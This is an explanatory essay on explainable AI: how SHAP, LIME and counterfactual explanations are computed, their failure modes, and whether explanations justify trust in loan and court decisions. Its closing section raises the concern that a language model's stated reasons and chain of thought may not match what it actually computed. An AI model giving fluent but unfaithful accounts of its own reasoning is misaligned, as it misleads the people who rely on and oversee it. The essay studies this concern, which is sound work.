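# Why machine-learning decisions are hard to explain, and whether explanations can build public trust

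## What it means to explain a machine-learning decision and to trust it with good reason

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into ways of showing people why a program trained on data reached a particular decision. Such explanations are needed when these programs help make decisions that matter to people, such as whether a bank approves a loan or which patient a hospital treats first. Engineers want explanations to help them find mistakes. Companies and governments also hope that people will come to trust a system if they can see why it decided as it did.

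The hope that explanations will build trust is vague. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers called their models interpretable without defining the word. Many also promised trust, and Lipton asks whether that means confidence that the model is accurate, a feeling of ease, or a willingness to hand over control. This section therefore begins by defining these terms, mostly through the example of a loan application.

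### One loan application

Suppose a bank keeps records of several thousand past loans. Each record contains facts about the borrower, such as income and existing debt, and whether the borrower repaid. Each kind of fact is called a feature. A model is a program that gets its behaviour from data like these rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, a procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model to bring its outputs as close as it can to the recorded outcomes. When a new applicant comes along, the bank enters her features into the trained model and gets a prediction, a score for how likely she is to repay. The bank makes the decision separately, by picking a cut-off and refusing everyone who scores below it.

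A very small model might contain three numbers. It adds one point for every £1,000 of yearly income, subtracts two for every £1,000 of debt, and subtracts five for every late payment in the past two years. The bank lends to anyone who scores 20 or more. An applicant earns £30,000, owes £5,000 and has paid late three times, so her score is 30 − 10 − 15 = 5, and the bank turns her down. Real credit scoring can be fairly close to this. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its models with logistic regression, which also adds up weighted features, and gave interpretability as a reason.

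If the bank replaces this with a neural network, the features pass through many layers of intermediate sums before a score comes out. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) point out that the internal state of a modern model can run to millions of interdependent variables, which are extremely hard to convey to a layperson in a form she can reason with. This would be true even if the bank kept nothing secret. Given every number and enough time, the applicant could recompute her score and confirm the arithmetic, but she still wouldn't know whether debt or late payments sank her application, whether she had grounds to complain, or what to do before applying again. Wachter and colleagues think an explanation should serve roughly these purposes, by helping a person understand the decision, contest it, and know what to change.

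Research in psychology supports this view. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. Miller reports that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. The applicant may want to know why the bank refused her but accepted her brother, or why it refused her this year but accepted her last year, and these questions may have entirely different answers. People also expect an explanation to give one or two causes selected from many, and they find a statistical pattern unsatisfying unless it comes with a cause. A full print-out of the model doesn't answer any particular question, and it contains only statistical patterns.

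Making the model smaller only partly helps to explain its decisions. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish two obstacles. A model is inscrutable if nobody can give a sensible description of its rules, and nonintuitive if the rules are clear enough but nobody can see why they should hold. For example, Lipton describes a medical model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. That rule is easy to read, but it makes no sense until one learns that patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment, so fewer of them died. The model contains no record of this reason. Selbst and Barocas argue that to know why the rules are what they are, people need an account of how the model was developed as well as of the model itself.

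### Reading a model, or explaining it afterwards

The three-number loan model is simulatable in Lipton's sense, meaning that a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls a model simulatable if a human can inspect the whole of it at once and calculate its output. A model's size matters more here than its type, so a decision tree with thousands of branches may be harder to follow than a compact neural network, although people usually call trees interpretable and networks opaque.

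For a model that fails the test, the usual remedy is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a decision that a separate method produces after training without changing the model. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such explanations cannot always be right. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, it would be the model, and the bank would not need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. For example, an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten.

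Rudin argues that institutions should use readable models from the start, and that they often can. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm learned a list of three if-then rules from records in Broward County, Florida, using only age, sex and the number of past offences, and its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started from the assumption that the most accurate methods are often the least explainable. Gunning and Aha (2019) illustrate this in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* with a chart they label notional. Rudin replies that the chart was not based on data, and that for tables of meaningful features the difference in accuracy is often insignificant. Loan records are tables of that kind. Rudin grants that deep learning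 (the use of neural networks with many layers) brought large gains on images.

Most of the debate about explanations and trust is about opaque models, and it focuses mainly on three kinds of explanation. The small loan model can illustrate all three.

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. Suppose the average applicant earns £35,000, owes £4,000 and has one late payment, for a score of 22 points. The rejected applicant scored 17 points less, and an attribution divides that gap into 10 points for late payments, 5 for income and 2 for debt. Because this score is a sum of three terms, subtraction is enough to find each share. For models that are not simple sums, a widely used family of methods called SHAP divides the gap using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory.

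A counterfactual explanation states a smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter and colleagues introduced the idea with a similar loan refusal, in which the applicant earned £30,000 and would have got the loan with £45,000. This is also correct in the small model, where another 15 points would bring the applicant to 20. She would also have got the loan with no late payments, but clearing her whole debt would have left her at 15, still refused. Wachter and colleagues accept that one decision can have several counterfactuals, and think that giving a few varied ones is often more useful than giving only the nearest. Researchers call a counterfactual recourse when it serves as advice on how to get accepted later. The applicant cannot undo her three late payments, so the counterfactual about them is more useful as an explanation than as advice.

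The last kind is a reason that a clerk or a language model can state in words, such as "We declined your application because your recent payment record suggests that you may struggle with further borrowing."

These three accounts differ even though none contains an error and the model has only three numbers in it. The attribution ranks late payments first, while the counterfactual mentions only income.

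### Faithful, or only convincing

Suppose the bank's letter gives late payments as the reason for the applicant's score, when the score actually depended on her postcode. She may find the letter believable, but it is wrong about how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its prediction. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge acts on it.

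Unfaithful explanations are hard to detect. People cannot spot them by reading, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. Testing whether users make better decisions with the explanation does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would do better at their task, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked.

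Agreement between an explanation and a model's outputs is also weak evidence that the explanation describes the model's calculation. In Rudin's example, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the American data. An imitation of that model could use race and still reproduce most of its predictions. The explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" would fit the outputs well but misdescribe how the original model calculated them.

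Rudin's argument probably doesn't rule out post-hoc explanation altogether. Jacovi and Goldberg accept, as Rudin does, that an explanation simplifies and will therefore be inaccurate for some inputs. But they conclude that faithfulness is a matter of degree, and that researchers should measure how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. They would apply the same tests to models advertised as readable. Part of Rudin's argument also doesn't apply to counterfactuals, which only describe how the decision would change if the input were different. The bank can rerun the model with an income of £45,000 and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the counterfactual is exactly true of the model, though it reveals very little about how the model works.

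Stated reasons are the most at risk of the three of misrepresenting how a model decides. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions and a second model explained the first model's strategy in words. The researchers trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given, which did not ensure that its explanations matched the first model's strategy.

### Trust, and good reasons for it

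Trust here means a person's willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake. A loan officer who uses a model risks lending to someone who defaults, and an applicant risks being refused a loan she deserves. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) make such risk a condition of trust, and they conclude that experiments which ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task do not measure trust.

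Trust is also specific to what a system is expected to do. Jacovi and colleagues call this expected behaviour a contract and insist that it be stated. An officer may trust the loan model to rank applicants by risk but not trust it at all to treat ethnic groups fairly. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and a model is trustworthy for a given contract if it can fulfil it. Trust and trustworthiness can exist without each other, since people trust bad models and ignore good ones.

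Reliance, a third concept, is what a person does with the system's advice. In an example from *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a physician relies on a medical AI by letting it make a prediction and accepting the result. An overworked loan officer may follow every score a model produces, yet tell an interviewer that the model is useless. Overreliance means following advice that is wrong.

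Trust is warranted, for Jacovi and colleagues, when the system's trustworthiness is what causes it. Other writers call such trust justified or calibrated. The definition comes with a test:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Make the model worse, or better, or replace it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more their trust has moved with the model's quality, the more of it was justified.

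If an officer trusts the loan model because the software looks expensive, that trust is unjustified by this definition, even if the model is excellent. The officer would trust a worse model just as much if the bank put it behind the same screen. The officer's belief isn't absurd, since a firm with a large budget may pay for both a handsome screen and a good model.

The pneumonia model shows how distrust can be justified. A doctor who reads the model and finds its rule about asthma has good reason not to let it decide who gets intensive treatment, because it would deny asthma patients the care that had kept them alive. Here the explanation serves its purpose by lowering trust. Jacovi and colleagues count distrust of an untrustworthy model among the proper aims of explanation, along with trust in a trustworthy one.

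An explanation can make a model usable without changing its accuracy. Suppose a loan model is right half the time, no better than a coin toss, but is right for 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of the equally numerous self-employed. An explanation that reveals this difference lets the loan officer know when to follow the model.

Explanation is only one route to justified trust. People trust some doctors because they cite good studies, and others because they have a long record of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues call the first kind of trust intrinsic and the second extrinsic. Extrinsic trust in a model requires sound testing but no explanation. Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand how the model actually reasons and to find that this matches their existing idea of good reasoning on the task. A layperson who has no such idea gains little from seeing even the simplest decision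 tree.

Andrea Ferrario and Michele Loi use a stricter definition, in which trusting a system means relying on it without checking up on it. According to the summary of their argument in *The Meaning of “Explainability Fosters Trust in AI”* (Pedeferri, 2021), current explanation methods do not justify a doctor in checking a medical AI any less, except perhaps in a few simple uses. This argument concerns what doctors would be right to do, and only experiments can show how they actually respond to explanations.

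### What DARPA expected of explanations

The best-known statement linking explanation to trust came from DARPA, whose 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, asked for techniques that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The programme ran from 2017 to 2021. According to Gunning and Aha, eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The systems were meant for people who depend on their output, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which recommendations deserve a closer look.

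Slides by the programme's manager, Gunning (2017), titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, set out the reasoning. In one slide, a program labels a picture as a cat with a probability of 0.93, and the user asks, "When can I trust you?" In the future version, the program adds that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and the user thinks, "I know when to trust you". A diagram shows the steps from explanation to trust. In it, the explanation revises the user's mental model (their picture of how the system behaves), and a better mental model helps the user perform better. Appropriate trust then replaces the user's initial trust or mistrust, and leads to appropriate use.

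DARPA planned to test this. In the plan Gunning and Aha describe, people would do the same tasks with full explanations, with partial ones and with none, and also with an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. The teams would measure satisfaction, understanding and performance as well as trust.

Others often drop the word "appropriately" when they repeat the idea. Miller describes the field's running hypothesis as the belief that users will trust a system if they understand it, which overlooks users who understand a system and think less of it. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, call this belief a common assumption. They found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust in pooled data from 90 studies, but this correlation does not show whether the trust was deserved. DARPA's diagram covers only the user, whereas Wachter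 and colleagues want explanations for everyone affected by an automated decision, partly because they think society will not accept such decisions without trust.

Put together, the expectation is a chain of six steps, and the sections that follow test them.

1. Somebody can produce an explanation of the decision at all.
2. The explanation is faithful to what the model computed.
3. It stays true after the bank retrains the model or the economy changes, so that an applicant who raises her income to £45,000 does get the loan.
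4. The people who receive it understand it.
5. Their trust then follows the system's quality, down as well as up.
6. The trust of the wider public follows theirs, including people who have never seen an explanation and had no say in whether the bank used a model.

Trust can rise without most of this chain, but explanations justify public trust only when the whole chain is in place. A fluent letter that gives a false reason may reassure the applicant as well as a true one would, and she cannot tell them apart.

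## How explanations are computed from a trained model and what they leave out

Subtraction cannot isolate each feature's share of a score when the effect of one feature depends on another. A neural network might deduct many points for £5,000 of debt if the applicant earns £20,000 a year and hardly any if they earn £80,000, so no single number is "the points for debt". SHAP, LIME and counterfactual search instead run the trained model on altered copies of the applicant's record and measure how the score changes. Most of their weaknesses come from how they alter the record.

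### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. To explain an applicant's score, SHAP starts from the model's average score, before using any information about her. It then adds her features one at a time, recording how far each one moves the score, until it reaches her actual score. Because the size of each move depends on the order in which the features are added, SHAP averages each feature's moves over every possible order.

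Suppose a model uses only income and debt to give applicants an approval score between 0 and 1. The average score is 0.60 when neither feature is taken from a particular applicant, 0.50 when only her income is used, and 0.45 when only her debt is used. With both, the score is 0.20, which is her actual score. Adding her income first changes the score by −0.10 (from 0.60 to 0.50), and adding it after debt changes the score by −0.25 (from 0.45 to 0.20), so income's share is the average, −0.175. Adding her debt first changes the score by −0.15, and adding it after income changes the score by −0.30, so debt's share is −0.225. The two shares add up to −0.40, the gap between 0.60 and 0.20, and debt accounts for more of that gap than income does.

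For any number of features, the share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of features without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the average score when only the features in $S$ come from the applicant. The term in brackets is the change in the score when $i$ joins the group. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orders in which exactly that group comes before $i$. With two features, both fractions are one half, which gives the averages above.

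The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised this rule in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. Lundberg and Lee's argument for it is that it has no rivals of its kind. Among explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three conditions:

- The numbers sum to the model's score.
- A feature that is absent gets zero.
- A feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

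For a model that is a weighted sum of independent features, the formula simplifies to the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. This is the same subtraction used in the small loan model.

### The choice of comparison group

The proof of uniqueness applies only after someone has defined $v(S)$, and the definition they choose can affect the explanation. Most models cannot run with a feature missing. To get the score for income alone, the program keeps the applicant's income, substitutes other people's debts one at a time, and averages the results. These other people are the background data.

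Suppose the bank first uses everyone who ever applied as the background, then switches to approved customers only. The averages change, so the shares change too, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with approved customers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature from the applicant | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Income only | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Debt only | 0.45 | 0.65 |
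| Both | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Income's share** | −0.175 | −0.40 |
| **Debt's share** | −0.225 | −0.20 |

The main reason is now income. Both columns are correct, but one explains why she scored lower than applicants in general and the other why she scored lower than the people the bank accepts. These are different questions of the kind Miller described. A letter that gives debt as the main reason without naming the comparison group is incomplete.

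Real systems show the same effect. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a common shortcut that replaces the full background data with a summary made by clustering similar records. On credit records scored by a decision tree, the three top-ranked features differed from those computed with the full background by more than the study's threshold in 89% of comparisons. With 100 rows drawn at random from the data as the background, the figure was 6%. The researchers note that the clustered background defines a different quantity, so the discrepancy isn't simply an error. With random rows, however, the top features can change from one run to the next.

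### Correlated features, impossible people and the cost of exactness

SHAP replaces some of an applicant's values with those of background customers, which can create combinations that no real person would have. For example, an applicant who earns £15,000 a year may be given a background customer's £400,000 mortgage. The training data included no one like this, so the model's score is close to arbitrary, but SHAP still includes it in the average.

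Lundberg and Lee's definition avoids this in principle. It averages only over values that occur together with the features already known, so a low income would be paired with plausible debts. But such averages are hard to estimate, and the usual approximation treats the features as independent, which they are far from being in lending data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) puts the strength of the correlation between income and the debt-to-income ratio at roughly 0.7 to 0.85.

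Respecting the correlations also has a drawback, because it can give part of the credit for a score to a feature that the model never uses. Suppose a model uses income and ignores occupation, and the applicant has a badly paid occupation. The base value is 0.60, and her income brings the score to 0.40 whether or not her occupation is known. Knowing only her occupation brings the average to 0.45, because people in that job mostly earn little. The formula then assigns −0.125 to income and −0.075 to occupation. Occupation thus receives over a third of the gap, whereas it would have received zero if the program had filled in values independently.

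The choice of filling method matters to anyone who checks a model for discrimination. Independent filling gives ethnicity a share of zero whenever the model does not use it, even if the model uses postcodes that stand in for it. Filling that respects correlations can give ethnicity a large share even when the model never uses it. An auditor who does not know which method the software uses can easily draw the wrong conclusion from either result. Caraker and colleagues also give a computer-checked proof that, under strong correlation, no ranking of features can be faithful to each model, stable when the bank retrains, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair.

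Exact explanations take a lot of computation because each feature requires a calculation for every group of the other features, and the number of groups doubles with each feature added. With 20 features, there are 524,288 groups per feature and about a million groups altogether. If the background has 100 rows, an exact explanation of one decision takes about 100 million runs of the model. Programs therefore sample some of the groups and estimate the rest. Computing explanations can be slow even with few features. Hwang and colleagues report that explaining 9,000 credit decisions with ten features took about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics processor.

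### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had proposed a different approach a year before SHAP. Their method, LIME, gives up on describing the whole model and fits a simple one to its behaviour around a single input. For a text, it goes like this:

1. Make several thousand copies of the text, each with some words removed at random.
2. Run the original model on every copy and record its outputs.
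3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original text.
4. Pick a handful of words and fit a weighted sum to the recorded outputs, so that close copies count most.
5. Report the weights of those words as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the original model $f$ near the input $x$, $\pi_x$ is the weighting by distance, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. Nothing in the procedure involves the true outcome. LIME imitates the model, including its errors.

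Explanations can be very useful for finding a model's errors. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on test posts. The explanation listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This reliance on headers is a good reason to distrust the classifier on posts from anywhere else, and nobody would have guessed it from the accuracy figure alone.

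The method's weak point is that the explanation depends on what counts as "near" the input. Suppose a loan model's score is flat for incomes up to £35,000 and then climbs steeply until £45,000. For an applicant on £30,000, a narrow neighbourhood gives income a weight of about zero, while a wide one gives it a large weight. Both lines fit their neighbourhoods, but neither shows that the score starts to climb at £35,000, which is what she would most like to know. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful straight line if the model curves sharply even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the line fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. They also point out that some behaviour cannot be expressed in terms of the chosen pieces at all. For example, a list of image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro".

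LIME and SHAP are closely related. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's fitting procedure returns Shapley values when it uses a particular set of distance weights, and a popular way of estimating SHAP values uses this approach. LIME's usual weights don't produce Shapley values, so its numbers don't necessarily add up to the model's score.

### The search for a counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues find counterfactuals by turning training around. In training, a program holds the records fixed and adjusts the model's weights until the outputs fit. In their search, the program holds the weights fixed and adjusts one applicant's record until the output reaches a target. It solves

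$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

where $x$ is the applicant's record, $x'$ the altered record, $y'$ the score she needs, and $d$ a measure of the distance between the two records. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises straying from the facts. The program raises $\lambda$ step by step until the altered record scores close enough to the target. It also starts from several random points, since different starts can end in different places, and those different endings can serve as a varied set of counterfactuals.

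As with SHAP, the explanation can change while the model stays the same, because it depends on $d$, which sets how many pounds of income count as much as one late payment. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies between people, then adding up the results. In the small loan model, the rejected applicant could get the loan with £15,000 more income or with no late payments instead of three. If incomes typically vary by £10,000 and late payments by one, the income change has a length of 1.5 and the late payments change a length of 3, so the letter mentions income, the shorter change. If the bank's customers earn similar amounts and incomes vary by only £4,000, the income change has a length of 3.75, so the letter mentions late payments instead.

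Wachter and colleagues tried the search on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. The data record race as 0 for white and 1 for Black. The first search returned race values of 0.3 and −1.0. When they restricted race to 0 or 1 but left the distance unscaled, the search returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Scaling the distance made the results sensible, and most students' counterfactuals changed only the exam score. For two Black students, the counterfactual changed both the exam score and their race to white. This is useless as advice, but it gives the students strong grounds for a complaint because it shows that the model depends on race.

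### What moves the score and what causes the outcome

All three methods describe the model. Rudin distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works, and readers easily confuse the two. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. "If he were not a Capricorn, I would not trust him" accurately describes the belief, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

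A loan model can be in the same position. Suppose people with landlines repay more often because they move house less, and the model has learned to use landlines as a predictor. An explanation that attributes an approval to the landline is faithful to the model, and so is a counterfactual in which getting one leads to approval. But installing a landline doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. If many applicants install one to get approved, the bank will approve people whose risk has not changed.

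Advice based on counterfactuals can also fail because features often change together. A counterfactual might change only income, but an applicant who takes a better-paid job also resets her time with her employer, which may count against her. Wachter and colleagues deliberately omit a causal model because building one and explaining it to the public is extremely hard. They recommend counterfactuals partly as a way for people to spot errors in their records. Unlike spotting errors, giving advice requires causal knowledge, and the model must also stay the same until the applicant has acted on the advice.

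### Testing explanations against the model

The faults described so far follow from the definitions. Experiments are needed to test whether explanations match models in practice. The best-known early ones examined saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a neural network's output.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map which explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network to memorise the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. Two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed. Guided backpropagation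 and a variant of it failed, and in the first test their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Some maps that would have looked convincing to the eye also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained network.

The 2018 verdict on individual methods did not last. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. A picture of a single digit contains little to highlight except the digit. When pictures contained several objects and only one decided the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The general lesson of 2018, that a map can look right and contain nothing about the network, has held up better. Passing is also weak evidence, because a map can point at the correct region and still leave out what the network did with it. Rudin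 shows saliency maps for one picture of a dog, computed once for the label "Siberian husky" and once for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

A bank with tables of records faces a different difficulty because it can run several explanation methods and get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a loan refusal in which one explanation treated a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another treated it as a reason against refusing.

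The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS criminal records, which have seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they worked with large patches, but two gradient methods that worked with single pixels had a correlation of about zero.

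Disagreement does not prove that any method is wrong, and the small loan model shows why. A gradient is the change in the score per unit of a feature, which in that model is simply the feature's weight. Some methods multiply the gradient by the feature's value, and SHAP multiplies it by the distance from the average. For the rejected applicant, who earns £30,000, owes £5,000 and has paid late three times, this gives:

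| | Gradient | Gradient × value | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 30 | −5 |
| Debt | −2 | −10 | −2 |
| Late payments | −5 | −15 | −10 |

The features rank in a different order in each of the three columns, and every entry is correct. Krishna and colleagues found a similar split among the gradient methods, some of which consistently agreed with each other and disagreed with the rest.

Users rarely know which question each column answers. Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked how they chose between them. In 86% of the responses, people described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no rule. When SHAP was one of the conflicting methods, people chose it two thirds of the time. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the explanation methods agree more, but two methods can agree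 and both be unfaithful to the model. Developers can also make explanations misleading on purpose, and agreement between methods does not protect against this.

### The impossibility result

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what, if anything, a user can infer from an attribution. It considers methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method gives numbers that sum to the gap between the applicant's score and the average. A linear method treats a feature separately whenever the model does not combine it with others. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

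In their theorem, a user tries to tell two kinds of model apart, for example one whose score rises with income around the applicant's level and one whose score falls. If the class of models is flexible enough, no rule for reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. Across the models in question, any rule's lowest rate of correctly detecting one kind can never exceed its highest rate of mistaking the other kind for it.

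A model that uses only income shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose the average score is 0.60 and the applicant's is 0.20. Completeness requires income's attribution to be −0.40, whatever the model does at other incomes. In one such model, the score rises as income increases from hers. In another, it falls until income reaches £35,000 and then rises. A £3,000 raise would improve her score under the first model and lower it under the second, although the attribution is −0.40 in both. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs always exist among flexible models, because the attribution also depends on how the model treats people very different from the applicant.

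A negative number for income therefore doesn't mean that more income would lower the score, and a zero doesn't mean that the model ignores income. People do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

The theorem covers the worst case and does not apply to linear models. In the table above, SHAP gives income −5 although more income would help, but a reader who knows that the applicant earns less than average can work out the direction. To see whether ordinary networks behave like the worst case, the researchers trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and compared how the model's output changed with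 what the attribution suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because they use only the model's behaviour near the input. On images, every method was about as accurate as guessing.

The proposed remedy is to decide what you want to know and then run the model to find out. To learn whether ten features influence a reasonably smooth model, about 20,000 runs are enough to catch over 90% of real effects of a given size with no false alarms. An exact SHAP calculation for ten features and 100 background rows takes 102,400 runs. The result therefore favors counterfactuals, which directly describe what the model does with a different input, over attributions as a source of advice. SHAP still correctly divides among the features the gap between a prediction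 and the average for a comparison group.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), Afroogh, Ahmed and a large group of colleagues from universities and companies, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argue that the field should stop trying to win users' trust with approximate post-hoc explanations of opaque networks. They would have qualified experts test predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify systems on that basis. This would replace intrinsic trust with extrinsic trust, as described in the previous section. They still consider explanation tools useful to engineers for debugging, as the newsgroup classifier example suggests.

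### Models that are readable from the start

A bank that uses a readable model avoids the problem because the model needs no separate explanation. Rudin argues for such models partly because three rules matched COMPAS's accuracy, and partly because of the circumstances in which models are used.

Opaque scores with many inputs are prone to clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the 130-odd entries that COMPAS needs, well over half of all forms contain an error. If a score needs only three entries, a defendant can check them. People also need to combine a score with facts it leaves out. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot correct for it. Adding an explanation may make things worse, because engineers then have two models to troubleshoot.

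Rudin also argues that readable models can be more accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains, which a comparison on a fixed dataset can't measure, came from reading the results, noticing errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and then reprocessing it.

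One objection to interpretable models, which Rudin concedes, is that a company cannot easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Another comes from an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-workers, cited by Krishna and colleagues, in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's mistakes. If that result holds generally, people who can read a model will not necessarily check it.

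Correlated features also cause problems for readable models. The lasso, a popular way to keep a weighted sum short, sets many weights to zero. Caraker and colleagues show that when two features carry the same information, it can put all the weight on one and none on the other. A bank that sees "income: 4, debt ratio: 0" has an exact description of its model, but it would be wrong to conclude that debt has no bearing on repayment.

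Whether interpretable models lose accuracy seems to depend on the kind of data. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, notes that logistic regression and decision trees remain competitive and widely used in credit scoring, which supports Rudin on tables of meaningful features. But Li also reports that models with built-in explanations typically lose significant accuracy. To avoid this loss, Li proposes a system in which language models write explanations of the patterns in the data, use them to make predictions, and revise them when the predictions fail. The system was more accurate than both opaque and interpretable competitors at predicting which customers would leave a company, how long patients would survive, and what viewers of a streaming service would click on.

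This is good evidence that explaining and predicting can help each other, but it doesn't meet Rudin's standard. Li counts an explanation as faithful if it matches the true patterns in the data, whereas Rudin, like Jacovi and Goldberg, requires it to match what the model computes. Li's system still makes its predictions with a language model whose calculation nobody can follow by reading the explanation. For loan decisions, a bank can measure how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using a readable model. It can train a short model and an opaque one on the same records, then compare their errors on loans left out of training. The same comparison isn't possible for an assistant that answers questions in ordinary language, because no three-rule model can do that job.

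## Whether language models' stated reasons match what they compute

A bank that uses a language model to assess applications can ask the model why it turned someone down. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, one word or part of a word at a time, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer people. The reply takes seconds, is fluent and tends to convince readers, and the bank doesn't have to choose a comparison group or a measure of distance. But the model generates this reply like any other text, by producing words that are likely to come next, and nothing in that process ensures that the words match the calculation behind the refusal. The explanation can therefore be wrong even though the same network made the decision, unlike in the system Lipton described, where one model acted and a second explained.

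### Working written before the answer

Many language models write out some working, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a typical model writes that 5² + 12² = 169, that the third side is 13 cm, and that the total is 30 cm. Reasoning models have had extra training, largely by trial and error with rewards for good answers, to write much longer working, which they often produce separately from the answer.

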